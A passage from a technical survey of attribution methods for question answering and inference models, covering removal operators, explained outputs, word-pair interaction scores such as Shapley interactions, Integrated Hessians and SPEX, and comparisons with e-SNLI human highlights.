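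Some researchers also leave certain tokens out of their features. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) skips punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. This makes explanations easier to read but prevents them from showing that the model relied on a punctuation mark.

### The text that may change

Let $f(q,c)$ be the explained output for question $q$ and context $c$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for an emptied text. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide a total among the features, and that total depends on whether the question, the context, or both may change.

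| Text that may change | Total that the scores divide |
|---|---|
| Context only | $f(q,c) - f(q,\varnothing)$ |
| Question only | $f(q,c) - f(\varnothing,c)$ |
| Both | $f(q,c) - f(\varnothing,\varnothing)$ |

If a language model learned the answer in training, $f(q,\varnothing)$ is already high, which leaves little to divide among the context words. Their scores show what the documents added, but not whether the model processed the question correctly, because the question words get no scores.

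Holding one text fixed can also resolve the ambiguity in the guitar and banjo example. When words from both sentences could change, "guitar" had a Shapley value of 0.5 in all three models. If the hypothesis always stays visible, the value of "guitar" is 1 in the both-words model, 0.5 in the additive model and 0 in the either-word model. "Banjo" then has no score. Fixing the premise instead would give it one, but the scores from the two analyses don't share a common total. In the both-words model, they add up to 2.

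Researchers who study passages usually leave the question unchanged. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, never replace question or claim words on BoolQ, FEVER and two similar datasets, because those words determine what the model should do with the document. Ye and colleagues note that masking some words in a question often turns it into nonsense, so it is unclear what the model should answer.

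Mudrakarta and colleagues did the reverse because they wanted to study question words. For the image model, they had to exclude every case in which an empty question produced the same top answer as the full one, because there was no change of answer to explain. The boundary between texts can also be unclear, as it was with their table model. Its software adds symbols to the question wherever a word matches the table, and the researchers scored these symbols as question words. They also had to blank a separate set of match signals while leaving the table in place.

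A paper can report both versions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, has one test that alters only the image and another that alters both the image and the question.

### The removal operator

Removing "guitar" from "a man playing an electric guitar" could mean deleting it, replacing it with a padding or mask token, setting its embedding to zero, hiding its position from the attention mechanism, or substituting another word. These methods can test different things. Deletion leaves "a man playing an electric". A program that fills the gap with a likely word might choose "keyboard", which still contradicts "banjo", so "guitar" would get a low score. That score would correctly reflect that other instruments would have led to the same prediction, but it wouldn't mean the model had ignored "guitar".

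Sarpong and Commey describe the difference in terms of the value function, which gives the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Two common versions are

$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The version on the left replaces the missing features $\bar S$ with fixed reference values $x'$. The version on the right averages the output over realistic inputs that contain the visible features. If the reference values are drawn from real data instead, the two versions give the same result only when the features are independent. The features in SNLI clearly aren't independent, because a worker wrote each hypothesis after reading the premise.

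A person can also choose the substitutes. For the astronaut question, Ye and colleagues make four versions by putting "French" or "German" in each biography. The answer should be yes only when both astronauts are German. The version with two French astronauts would reveal a model that only checks whether the nationalities match, and deletion could easily miss this flaw.

BERT's input includes tokens that belong to neither the question nor the passage, namely a marker at the start and a separator after each text. If a method removes a separator, the model may no longer detect where the question ends, and a drop in the output isn't evidence about any word. *Bert SQUAD Interpret*, a tutorial for the attribution library Captum, therefore defines these markers separately from the padding token that replaces ordinary words. Prompts for chat models contain similar markers, which *Tracing the Evidence*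 never alters.

In extractive question answering, deleting a word before the answer also changes the answer's position. SHAP's *Explaining a Question Answering Transformers Model* uses a passage that begins "When I got home today I saw my cat on the table". "Cat" is the ninth word. If someone deletes "today", the ninth word becomes "on", and the start score for position nine now belongs to a different word. The SHAP example therefore hides words without changing the number of tokens. Removing "cat" also prevents the model from selecting it as the answer, so some of the word's high importance score would come from the format of the task, regardless of why the model chose it.

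Integrated gradients needs a baseline instead of a removal operator, but choosing one is much like choosing the other. Sundararajan and colleagues used zero embeddings as the baseline for question classification, while Mudrakarta and colleagues used padding. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists both baselines, along with a mask token and the average embedding. It also describes sequential integrated gradients, which is closer to occlusion because it replaces one word at a time with a mask token and holds the others fixed.

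*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in integrated gradients with a zero baseline on a SQuAD example, and suggests that zero doesn't suit word embeddings. A mask token makes more sense as a baseline if the model has learned to treat it as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token with a diffusion language model, which learns this by filling in masked tokens at every position. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next token, so they have no trained equivalent.

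### When removal produces unfamiliar text

Most of these operators produce out-of-distribution input, meaning text unlike anything in the training data. Hase and colleagues think the usual objection, that the unfamiliar text itself may have lowered the output, is too weak for a single trained model, because replacing the words undoubtedly caused the prediction to change.

Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar input, the prediction also depends on chance factors such as the network's random initial weights. Suppose BERT learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and someone explains its predictions by replacing each word with a mask token. Every score then depends on the model's output when the input is just the mask token, which the model was never trained to classify.

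Hase and colleagues compared five operators for removing tokens on SNLI and a film-review dataset, with ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and used accuracy to judge how familiar the altered text was. Hiding tokens from attention and replacing them with a mask token worked best. With RoBERTa on SNLI, accuracy was up to 5.48 points higher with the better of these two than with the best of the other three. Filling the gaps with likely words and averaging the predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator. Part of that gap may come from using accuracy as the measure, since a natural substitute, such as "banjo" for "guitar", can change the correct label.

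Their remedy, counterfactual training, familiarizes the model with damaged inputs by adding a copy of every training example that keeps the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Across six datasets, accuracy on normal inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points. On damaged inputs, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators almost disappeared.

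The retraining also changed the explanations' scores. For random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best, comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. On SNLI, its sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.5 to 15.4. So a fragment of the input could make the standard models slightly more confident than the full pair did, but even the best fragment that random search found left the retrained models somewhat less confident.

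Retraining the models can even change how methods rank. Anchors looks for a set of words that nearly always fixes the prediction. On SNLI sufficiency, where lower scores are better, it beat LIME with standard models (11.9 to 20.0) but lost with retrained ones (31.0 to 27.1). Only a search designed by Hase and colleagues consistently beat random search with the same computing budget. It directly optimises the scores used to judge it, so this result is not very surprising.

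Feng and colleagues trained models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Hase and colleagues do almost the opposite with counterfactual training, which teaches a model to predict the original label from whatever words are left. If hypotheses that mention a banjo are usually contradictions, the model should learn to predict contradiction from "banjo" alone. Its output on a fragment then has a clear meaning, because it estimates how likely the label is given the visible words. But the training might also make the model rely more on the hypothesis-only clues that make inference models unreliable. Counterfactual training also produces a new model, so it can't explain one already in use.

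For large language models, retraining is rarely practical. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters without it. The study kept the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, deleted or replaced the rest, and counted how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping random sets of the same size. On a version of SNLI, attention weights for Llama-3.2 did slightly better than gradient scores when the other tokens were deleted, beating the random sets 86.4% of the time compared with 83.7%. When the other tokens were replaced with words from other examples, attention did far worse than gradients, at 42.6% compared with 83.4%.

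With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method did worse than random. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two operators and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. Agreement between operators is reassuring, although both of theirs produce odd text.

They also tried special tokens on GPT-2 with film reviews. The win rate of attention weights fell from 59.8% with deletion to about 13% when padding or unknown-word tokens replaced the other words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks words in language models' prompts with a special token and says this avoids out-of-distribution effects, which seems doubtful for any model that never saw such a token in training. At the very least, comparisons should use the same operator throughout, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language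 Models* (2026) recommends.

### The explained output

For an inference model, the obvious output is the probability of a label. Some researchers use the logit instead, the raw score $z_k$ that the model turns into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. So if a word raises the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction by 2 each, its score is 2 when the explained output is a logit and 0 when it is a probability.

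An answer span has a start and an end, and the SHAP example explains their scores as separate functions. One answer therefore has two explanations, which may differ. For example, a question word such as "where" might help the model find the start of a place name, while a comma after the name might help more with finding its end. Explaining the sum of the start and end log-probabilities gives a single explanation.

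For a generated answer, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses the log-probability of the whole text. Because this is a sum over answer tokens, and because occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all preserve sums, the scores for the whole answer are the sums of the scores for its tokens:

$$a_i\bigl(\log p(y \mid x)\bigr) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_i\bigl(\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\bigr).$$

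The calculation keeps the answer fixed and scores each token given the earlier ones. After "Andrew", the model may easily predict "Wood" without the document, so the calculation attributes little of "Wood" to the document. In a long answer, many tokens only complete a name or a grammatical construction, and they can add noise to the total.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) instead explains only the logit of the first token when an answer has several. This takes little compute and is probably enough for many short answers. But if the candidates are "New York" and "New Jersey", explaining the first token can't show why the model chose one over the other.

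The difference between two candidates addresses that problem directly:

$$f(x) = \log p(y^A \mid x) - \log p(y^B \mid x).$$

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a made-up document places the headquarters of Newport County football club in Ankara, while the answer the model learned in training is Newport. Suppose the word "headquartered" raises the log-probability of both cities by 2. It then scores 2 in an explanation of why the model answered "Ankara", but 0 in an explanation of why it preferred Ankara to Newport. The word "Ankara" in the document would probably score highly in both. The drawback of the second kind of explanation is that someone has to choose the alternative answer, and that choice can change the explanation.

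### Facts as features

Input features can also be facts from a database. *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (Sydorova, Poerner and Roth, 2019) explains a model that fills in blanks, such as "Chicago is the third most populous city in ___", using web sentences and Freebase, a database of facts. Each fact links a subject, such as a film company, to an object, such as a character, through a relation. The model goes through the relevant facts and sentences three times, weighting them by attention, and then chooses the person, place or thing whose embedding best matches the result.

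Each fact or sentence is one feature, and the question stays fixed. Removing a feature means leaving it out of the set. This disrupts the input less than deleting a word from a sentence, because the model already handles sets of different sizes. The explained output is the logit $z$ of the chosen answer $a$, so a fact that raised the logits of all answers equally would still get credit.

Sydorova and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation. Input perturbation is occlusion divided by the original logit. For a fact $e$ in the set $F$ and a question $q$,

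$$\phi(e) = \frac{z(q,F,a) - z(q,F\setminus\{e\},a)}{z(q,F,a)}.$$

For LIME, they drew 1,000 random sets of facts per question, keeping each fact with probability one half, and fitted a linear model without giving extra weight to sets close to the original. They also used the attention weights from the first pass, from the last pass, and averaged over all three passes.

To test the methods without human labels, they mixed fake facts into the input. They took the facts for an unrelated question and swapped in names from the original one, which produced sentences such as "The Libertarian is a Disney political party created in 1971." If the model could answer correctly from the fake facts alone, they drew new ones. They kept the 2,661 of 9,309 questions that the model answered correctly from the real and fake facts together. An explanation passed if its highest-scoring fact was real.

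| Method | Highest-scoring fact was real |
|---|---|
| Input perturbation | 97% |
| LIME | 85% |
| Attention, last pass | 80% |
| Attention, average | 78% |
| Attention, first pass | 69% |
| Random choice | 55% |

The test is easy to pass because any real fact counts, even one irrelevant to the answer. It is still good evidence that input perturbation is better than attention at avoiding the planted facts. LIME might have done better with more samples, because some questions have thousands of facts.

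In the human study, 25 computer science students, researchers and IT professionals completed 600 tasks, 200 for each method. Each task showed a question, an answer that two versions of the model agreed on, and the five highest-scoring facts for each version. One version was much better (an F1 score of 40 versus 23), but participants didn't know which. They rated which list explained the answer better on a five-point scale, and their ratings were converted to scores from 0 (definitely the worse model's list) to 1 (definitely the better model's).

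Input perturbation scored 0.524, LIME 0.476 and average attention 0.386. Sydorova and colleagues take this as support for the automatic test, which ranked the methods in the same order. The support is weak because the difference between input perturbation and LIME wasn't statistically significant, and 73% of the responses for input perturbation were "difficult to say". In 120 of its 200 tasks, the two lists were identical. If all the responses to those tasks were "difficult to say", the average for the other 80 was about 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. The result for attention is clearer, and worse, because people preferred the weaker model's facts in 49.5% of tasks and the better model's in 19.5%. Participants also said that the database facts were hard to read, so some of their difficulty may have come from using these facts as features.

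## How can an explanation score pairs of words across two texts?

To show that a model compared "guitar" with "banjo", an explanation can give the pair an interaction score, calculated from four runs of the model with different words visible:

$$I_{ij} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{only } i) - f(\text{only } j) + f(\text{neither}).$$

The three models of the guitar pair have identical Shapley values but different interaction scores. The both-words model gets 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the additive model 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, and the either-word model 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive score means the words strengthen each other, and a negative score means they overlap, as synonyms do.

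The score also shows which words a model compares. When the hypothesis is "a woman playing banjo", the pairs "man"/"woman" and "guitar"/"banjo" each score 0.5 for the model that compares the right words, and every other pair scores 0. For the model that compares the wrong words, "man"/"banjo" and "guitar"/"woman" each score 0.5.

The interaction score still depends on which model output is explained. Suppose a two-label classifier has a logit of 0 with neither word, 2 with only one and 4 with both. The interaction score for the logit is 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so the interaction score for the probability is −0.28, only because a probability can't rise above 1.

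### Averaging over the rest of the text

In a real input, the interaction between two words depends on which other words are visible. For example, a model might answer the question about the two astronauts by outputting 1 when "both", "Germany" and "French" are all visible, and 0 otherwise. The interaction score of "Germany" and "French" is then 1 if "both" is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

The Shapley interaction index averages over all these contexts. As before, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and $N$ is the full set of $n$ features:

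$$I^{\text{Sh}}_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\bigr].$$

The fraction gives every context size the same total weight and divides it equally among the contexts of that size. In the astronaut example, each of the three pairs gets 0.5. But a model that added 0.5 for each visible pair would get the same scores, so pair scores can't reveal that the first model needs all three words. For larger groups, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general form of the bracketed difference for a group $S$ in a context $T$:

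$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

For the three words together, this is 1 in the model that needs all of them and 0 in the model that adds up pairs.

Calculating the index exactly takes $2^n$ model runs, as many as ordinary Shapley values. For an average SNLI example of 22 tokens, those runs also give the scores of all 231 token pairs. Sampling is faster but still slow. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, estimated the index for a small network from 200 samples and projected that 1,000 inputs with 500 features each would take 1,000 hours. Scoring each pair in a single context, with the rest of the text left in place, takes only $n(n+1)/2 + 1$ runs, which is 254 for 22 tokens but 80,201 for a 400-token passage.

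### Removing words

Bivariate Shapley measures how much one word matters when another is already visible. Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, choose a word $j$, set the output to zero whenever $j$ is hidden, and calculate ordinary Shapley values for the other words. They then repeat this for every $j$. The score of word $i$ given word $j$ is

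$$B_{i \mid j} = \sum_{\{j\} \subseteq S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the Shapley formula restricted to contexts that contain $j$. The score can differ by direction. In the negative review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", the Shapley value of "surprisingly" counted towards a positive label. But its score given "worst" was zero, while "worst" still had an effect given "surprisingly". "Worst" and "awful" scored zero in both directions, which suggests they were interchangeable.

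The method needs only the model's outputs. With sampled Shapley values, it took 207 seconds per film review, and a version based on Kernel SHAP was much faster but slightly less accurate. To check the scores, Masoomi and colleagues masked the words that the method marked as redundant, and accuracy on film reviews stayed at 100%. Masking all the other words cut it to 54%. That comparison is weak for text because only 3.5% of the words were redundant, and masking the other 96.5% of a review would probably lower accuracy whichever words were chosen.

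For two texts, the main problem is that the score mixes a word's own influence with the effect of the pair. In the four-word example, for the model that compares the right words, "man" scores 0.25 given "woman" but also 0.17 given "banjo", although the model never compares "man" with "banjo". In question answering, a decisive word such as "French" could likewise score highly when paired with many of the question's words. Masoomi and colleagues didn't test the method on question answering or inference.

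Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) introduced in *How does this interaction affect me?*, separates finding interactions from scoring them. To find them, it calculates the interaction score of each pair twice, with all the other words visible and with all of them hidden, and averages the squares:

$$\omega_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(I_{ij}^{\text{full}}\bigr)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(I_{ij}^{\text{empty}}\bigr)^2.$$

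It then merges the strongest pairs that share a word, which produces separate groups. The score of a group $G$ is the change in output when the model receives that group and nothing else:

$$\phi(G) = f(\text{only } G \text{ visible}) - f(\text{nothing visible}).$$

This also needs no access to the model's internals. The 47-word astronaut example would take 2,258 runs to cover every pair.

Tsang and colleagues separate the two steps because interaction scores can confuse readers. "Bad" and "awful" overlap, so together they lower a review's score by less than the sum of their separate effects. This gives them a positive interaction score even though the pair makes the review negative. On film reviews, Archipelago's most extreme phrase scores correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. This is less impressive than it looks,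 because running the model on a phrase alone is almost the same as having it classify the phrase, as the people did.

The approach assumes that a mixture of visible and hidden words creates no complex interactions of its own. It also assumes that a group makes sense in isolation, which is often false in question answering. To score "Germany" and "French", Archipelago would give the model just those two words, with no question to answer, and Ye and colleagues point out that such an input can be nonsensical. Merging is also a problem because a question word such as "both" may interact with many words in the passage, which would put them all in one group.

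### Taking second derivatives

Integrated Hessians, the method that Janizek and colleagues propose, avoids removing words one pair at a time. Integrated gradients gives word $i$ a score, and that score is itself a function of the input. Applying integrated gradients to it again shows how much word $j$ contributes to the importance of word $i$. For two different features,

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

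The second derivative measures how the effect of changing $x_i$ depends on $x_j$, so it is the interaction score for very small changes. All the $\Gamma_{ij}$, including each feature's term with itself, sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

The table shows how the removal methods and Integrated Hessians score "guitar" and "banjo". The Integrated Hessians scores come from the smooth versions of the three models.

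| Model | Interaction score | Bivariate Shapley | Archipelago, finding step | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-words | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Either-word | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |

Archipelago squares interactions, which removes the sign that distinguishes words that need each other from words that can replace each other. Its scoring step doesn't recover this difference, because it gives the pair 1 in both models. Integrated Hessians keeps the sign, but in the both-words model, $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$ account for only half of the output. The method assigns the other half to the words' separate effects, although neither word has any effect alone.

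The method needs the model's weights, and the model must have useful second derivatives. Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is made of flat pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a similar smooth curve when they calculate the explanation. This requires no retraining, but the scores are then calculated on a slightly different network.

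On film reviews, the scores captured some sensible word combinations. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network classified the sentence as negative, and its main interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad", were negative.

On text, Janizek and colleagues tested the method only for sentiment analysis. In question answering, the embeddings between the baseline and the input wouldn't correspond to real words, a weakness that Ye and colleagues mention for integrated gradients. For a long passage, the baseline also erases the question with the rest of the input unless someone holds the question fixed, and then the question words have no pair scores.

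### Scoring the model's attention links

Each attention head in a transformer has a matrix $A$ with a weight for every pair of tokens. The entry $A_{ij}$ determines how much token $i$ takes from token $j$. But a large weight doesn't mean that the link affected the answer. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) found large weights on BERT's separator token that contributed little to the model's prediction.

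Their method, attention attribution, applies integrated gradients to the links instead of the words. It starts with all the weights at zero, so that no token takes anything from another, and raises them in proportion to their actual values. For head $h$,

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F(\alpha A)$ is the model's output with the scaled weights and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps, which takes about a second for 128 tokens on one graphics card. The words themselves stay in place throughout, so the method never has to give the model half a question. It does need full access to the model.

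In one MultiNLI example that BERT labelled a contradiction, the highest scores linked "don't" in one sentence with "I know" in the other. Hao and colleagues also attacked the model by taking the highest-scoring links from 3,000 examples and inserting the linked words into other inputs. Adding just "with" and "math" cut accuracy on MultiNLI entailments from 82.9% to 0.8%. The attack shows that the method can find word patterns that strongly affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the scores are right for an ordinary example, because the researchers selected the most extreme patterns.

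Hao and colleagues describe the calculation for one layer. Ye and colleagues, who applied it to question answering, say it scales the attention in all layers at once, with $A$ standing for every layer's weights. They argue that this distorts the gradients because the layers aren't independent. Normally, the model calculates the attention in layer 2 from the output of layer 1. If layer 1's attention is scaled to 10%, layer 2 should produce new weights, but the method forces it to use 10% of the old ones.

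For example, let $a$ be the weight of a link in layer 1, let $b$ be the weight of a link in layer 2, and let the output be $ab$. Suppose the model calculates $b$ from layer 1 so that $b = a$, and both are 1 in the real run. Switching off the layer 1 link lowers the output from 1 to 0. When the method scales both weights together by a factor $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, it treats $b$ as a separate input. The gradient for $a$ is then $b$, which equals $\alpha$, and the score is $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 0.5$. This score leaves out the part of the link's effect that comes from changing $b$.

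Ye and colleagues' layer-wise version scales one layer at a time and lets the model calculate the others as usual:

$$\text{Attr}(A^{(\ell)}) = A^{(\ell)} \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/\ell}\bigl(x, \alpha A^{(\ell)}\bigr)}{\partial A^{(\ell)}}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $x$ is the input and $F_{/\ell}$ is the output when only the attention in layer $\ell$ is replaced. In the example, $b$ now follows $a$, so the output is $a^2$, the gradient is $2\alpha$, and the score is $\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 1$. That is the full drop. The score of a token pair is the sum over all heads and layers:

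$$s_{ij} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \text{Attr}(A^{(\ell)})_{h,i,j}.$$

The layer 2 link also scores 1, so after the correction the two scores add up to 2 and no longer divide the output among the links. The calculation also takes longer, because with 20 steps per layer, BERT's 12 layers need 240 gradient calculations instead of 20.

Single-word methods misleadingly highlighted "documentary" in the HotpotQA question about two documentaries. The layer-wise scores instead put the weight on links with the question and gave little to links involving that word. The layer-wise version also did best in Ye and colleagues' wider test of whether explanations predict a model's answers to edited HotpotQA inputs.

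Both versions assume that a token's position still represents that token's own meaning in later layers. As with plain attention weights, a link to "French" may carry information from neighbouring words. Ye and colleagues also found that reordering the paragraphs of a context often changed the model's predictions, probably because the model had learned where answers tend to appear. None of the attributions they tested could show this dependence on paragraph order, since no word or pair of words was responsible.

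### Finding a few strong interactions in long inputs

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million groups of three. Scoring them all is impractical, but most may not matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in language models and found that a small fraction are large and the vast majority are close to zero.

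SPEX, a method from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, uses this sparsity to search for the large ones without trying every group. It first rewrites the model's output as a Fourier transform, which here is a sum with one coefficient $F(T)$ for each group of features $T$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T).$$

For a pair, $4F(\{i,j\})$ is the interaction score averaged over all contexts with equal weight. The pair coefficient is 0.25 for the both-words model, 0 for the additive model and −0.25 for the either-word model.

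SPEX then hides features in chosen combinations, so that the coefficients are combined into a few hundred sums. If only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient. To find which group of features a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with the visibility of certain features reversed. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the reversed features. The pattern of signs identifies the group, and SPEX uses an error-correcting code from telecommunications to decode the pattern despite noise. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the search on what is left.

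For 100 features and groups of up to five, SPEX takes about 20,000 model runs, far fewer than the 75 million possible groups of exactly five. It needs only the model's outputs, but it can fail if the interactions aren't sparse.

Kang and colleagues tested it on a small Llama model, with HotpotQA sentences as features and with the words of DROP, a dataset whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. The explained output measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer. They checked how well the recovered coefficients predicted this output, $\hat v(S)$, on 10,000 random selections of features:

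$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat v(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \bar v\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average output. On long inputs, SPEX improved on single-feature methods by up to about 20%. However, a random selection hides about half the features. If an answer depends on three sentences, only one selection in eight contains all of them, so $R^2$ mostly measures how well the explanation predicts the model's output on incomplete evidence.

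In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. In another case, Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, but GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". This interaction is more informative than a high score for "trolley" because it suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

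In the HotpotQA and DROP experiments, the features came only from the context, so these results don't show how a model matches a question with a passage. SPEX could find an interaction between two biographies, but not between "French" in one of them and "Germany" in the question. Including the question words as features would allow this, but it would require running the model on thousands of questions with missing words.

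Its successor, *ProxySPEX*, needs about a tenth as many runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that strong interactions tend to come in hierarchies. When they removed one feature from a strongly interacting group, the remaining group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. They measured this on sentiment and image captions, not on question answering.

ProxySPEX hides random sets of features, records the model's outputs, and fits a collection of decision trees to predict them. Trees suit hierarchies because they add one feature at a time. The algorithm then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest, of which about 200 are usually enough. Butler and colleagues used at most 7,168 model runs for a HotpotQA context of 128 sentences. Across four datasets, including HotpotQA and DROP, ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs roughly 15% to 25%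 better than a linear model with one weight per feature. With the same number of runs, SPEX was worse than the linear model at finding influential features on every dataset except the sentiment one.

The trees work less well when interactions don't form a hierarchy. If "never" and "fails" each made a review negative alone but cancelled each other exactly when together, neither word would have an average effect, so there would be no basis for a tree to split on either one first. Butler and colleagues also concede that interactions are harder to interpret than single-feature scores, which is one reason to group word pairs into phrases.

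A further problem is that the coefficients describe the trees and not the language model itself. Thies and colleagues address this in ProxySHAP by splitting each interaction into two parts:

$$I(v) = I(\hat v) + I(v - \hat v).$$

ProxySHAP calculates the trees' part exactly, with a faster algorithm than the one in ProxySPEX, and uses the same runs of the model to estimate the part that the trees miss. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. But the correction for what the trees miss becomes noisy as the number of features and the size of the groups increase. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, which covers an average SNLI pair but not a typical passage. For longer inputs, they advise using it only with a very large number of runs, so in practice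 the scores usually depend on how closely the trees match the model.

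## What reasons do people mark, and do explanations recover them?

When an explanation of the guitar pair links "guitar" with "banjo", most readers accept it because they would have given the same reason. Researchers test this plausibility by comparing explanations with the words people marked. The results depend on the explanation method, but also on who the annotators are and what instructions they receive.

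### Highlights for inference

To build *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to justify the labels of SNLI pairs. Each worker saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and then wrote a one-sentence explanation using at least half of those words. The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each test pair.

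The highlighting rules differ by label. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that covers the dataset, gives them in full.

| Label | Words in the premise | Words in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one | Optional |
| Contradiction | At least one | At least one |
| Neutral | Not allowed | At least one |

For neutral pairs, annotators could highlight words only in the hypothesis, so the highlights omit the premise words they compared them with. In one example, the premise describes a child in a swing with a woman behind her, and the hypothesis is about a young mother and her daughter. The worker wrote "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", but could highlight only "daughter" and "mother". If a method also highlights "child" and "woman", both count as errors, while an explanation of a model that ignored the premise could get a perfect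 score. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) avoids this problem by using highlights only for entailment and contradiction, where annotators marked about 18% of the words.

Contradictions have a different problem, because workers had to give only one reason. If the premise describes a man playing guitar and the hypothesis describes a woman playing banjo, a worker might mark only "guitar" and "banjo". A method that picks "man" and "woman" would then score zero, although that reason is equally good. For entailment, workers had to account for everything in the hypothesis that the premise didn't contain, and they often left something out. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the written explanations and found error rates of 20% for entailment, 9% for contradiction and 7% for neutral.

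Even a worker who marked all four words couldn't record that "man" goes with "woman" and "guitar" with "banjo". *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) argues that the highlights are only a by-product of getting people to write, and aren't explanations in themselves. But they are much easier to score than sentences, so researchers still use them.

### How well do the standard methods match?

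Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, compared several explanation methods with the e-SNLI highlights. Their model was an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, with attention between the two sentences, and was about 81% accurate. The simplest method selected every word whose attention weight exceeded a threshold. They also ran LIME and Anchors separately on the premise and the hypothesis, and trained a separate version of the model to predict the highlights. When a sentence pair had several sets of highlights, they combined them.

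| Method | Premise F1 | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention above a threshold | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
| Attention with extra training terms | 22.2 | 57.8 | Not given |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 | 10 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Model trained on the highlights | 55.7 | 65.4 | 0.02 |

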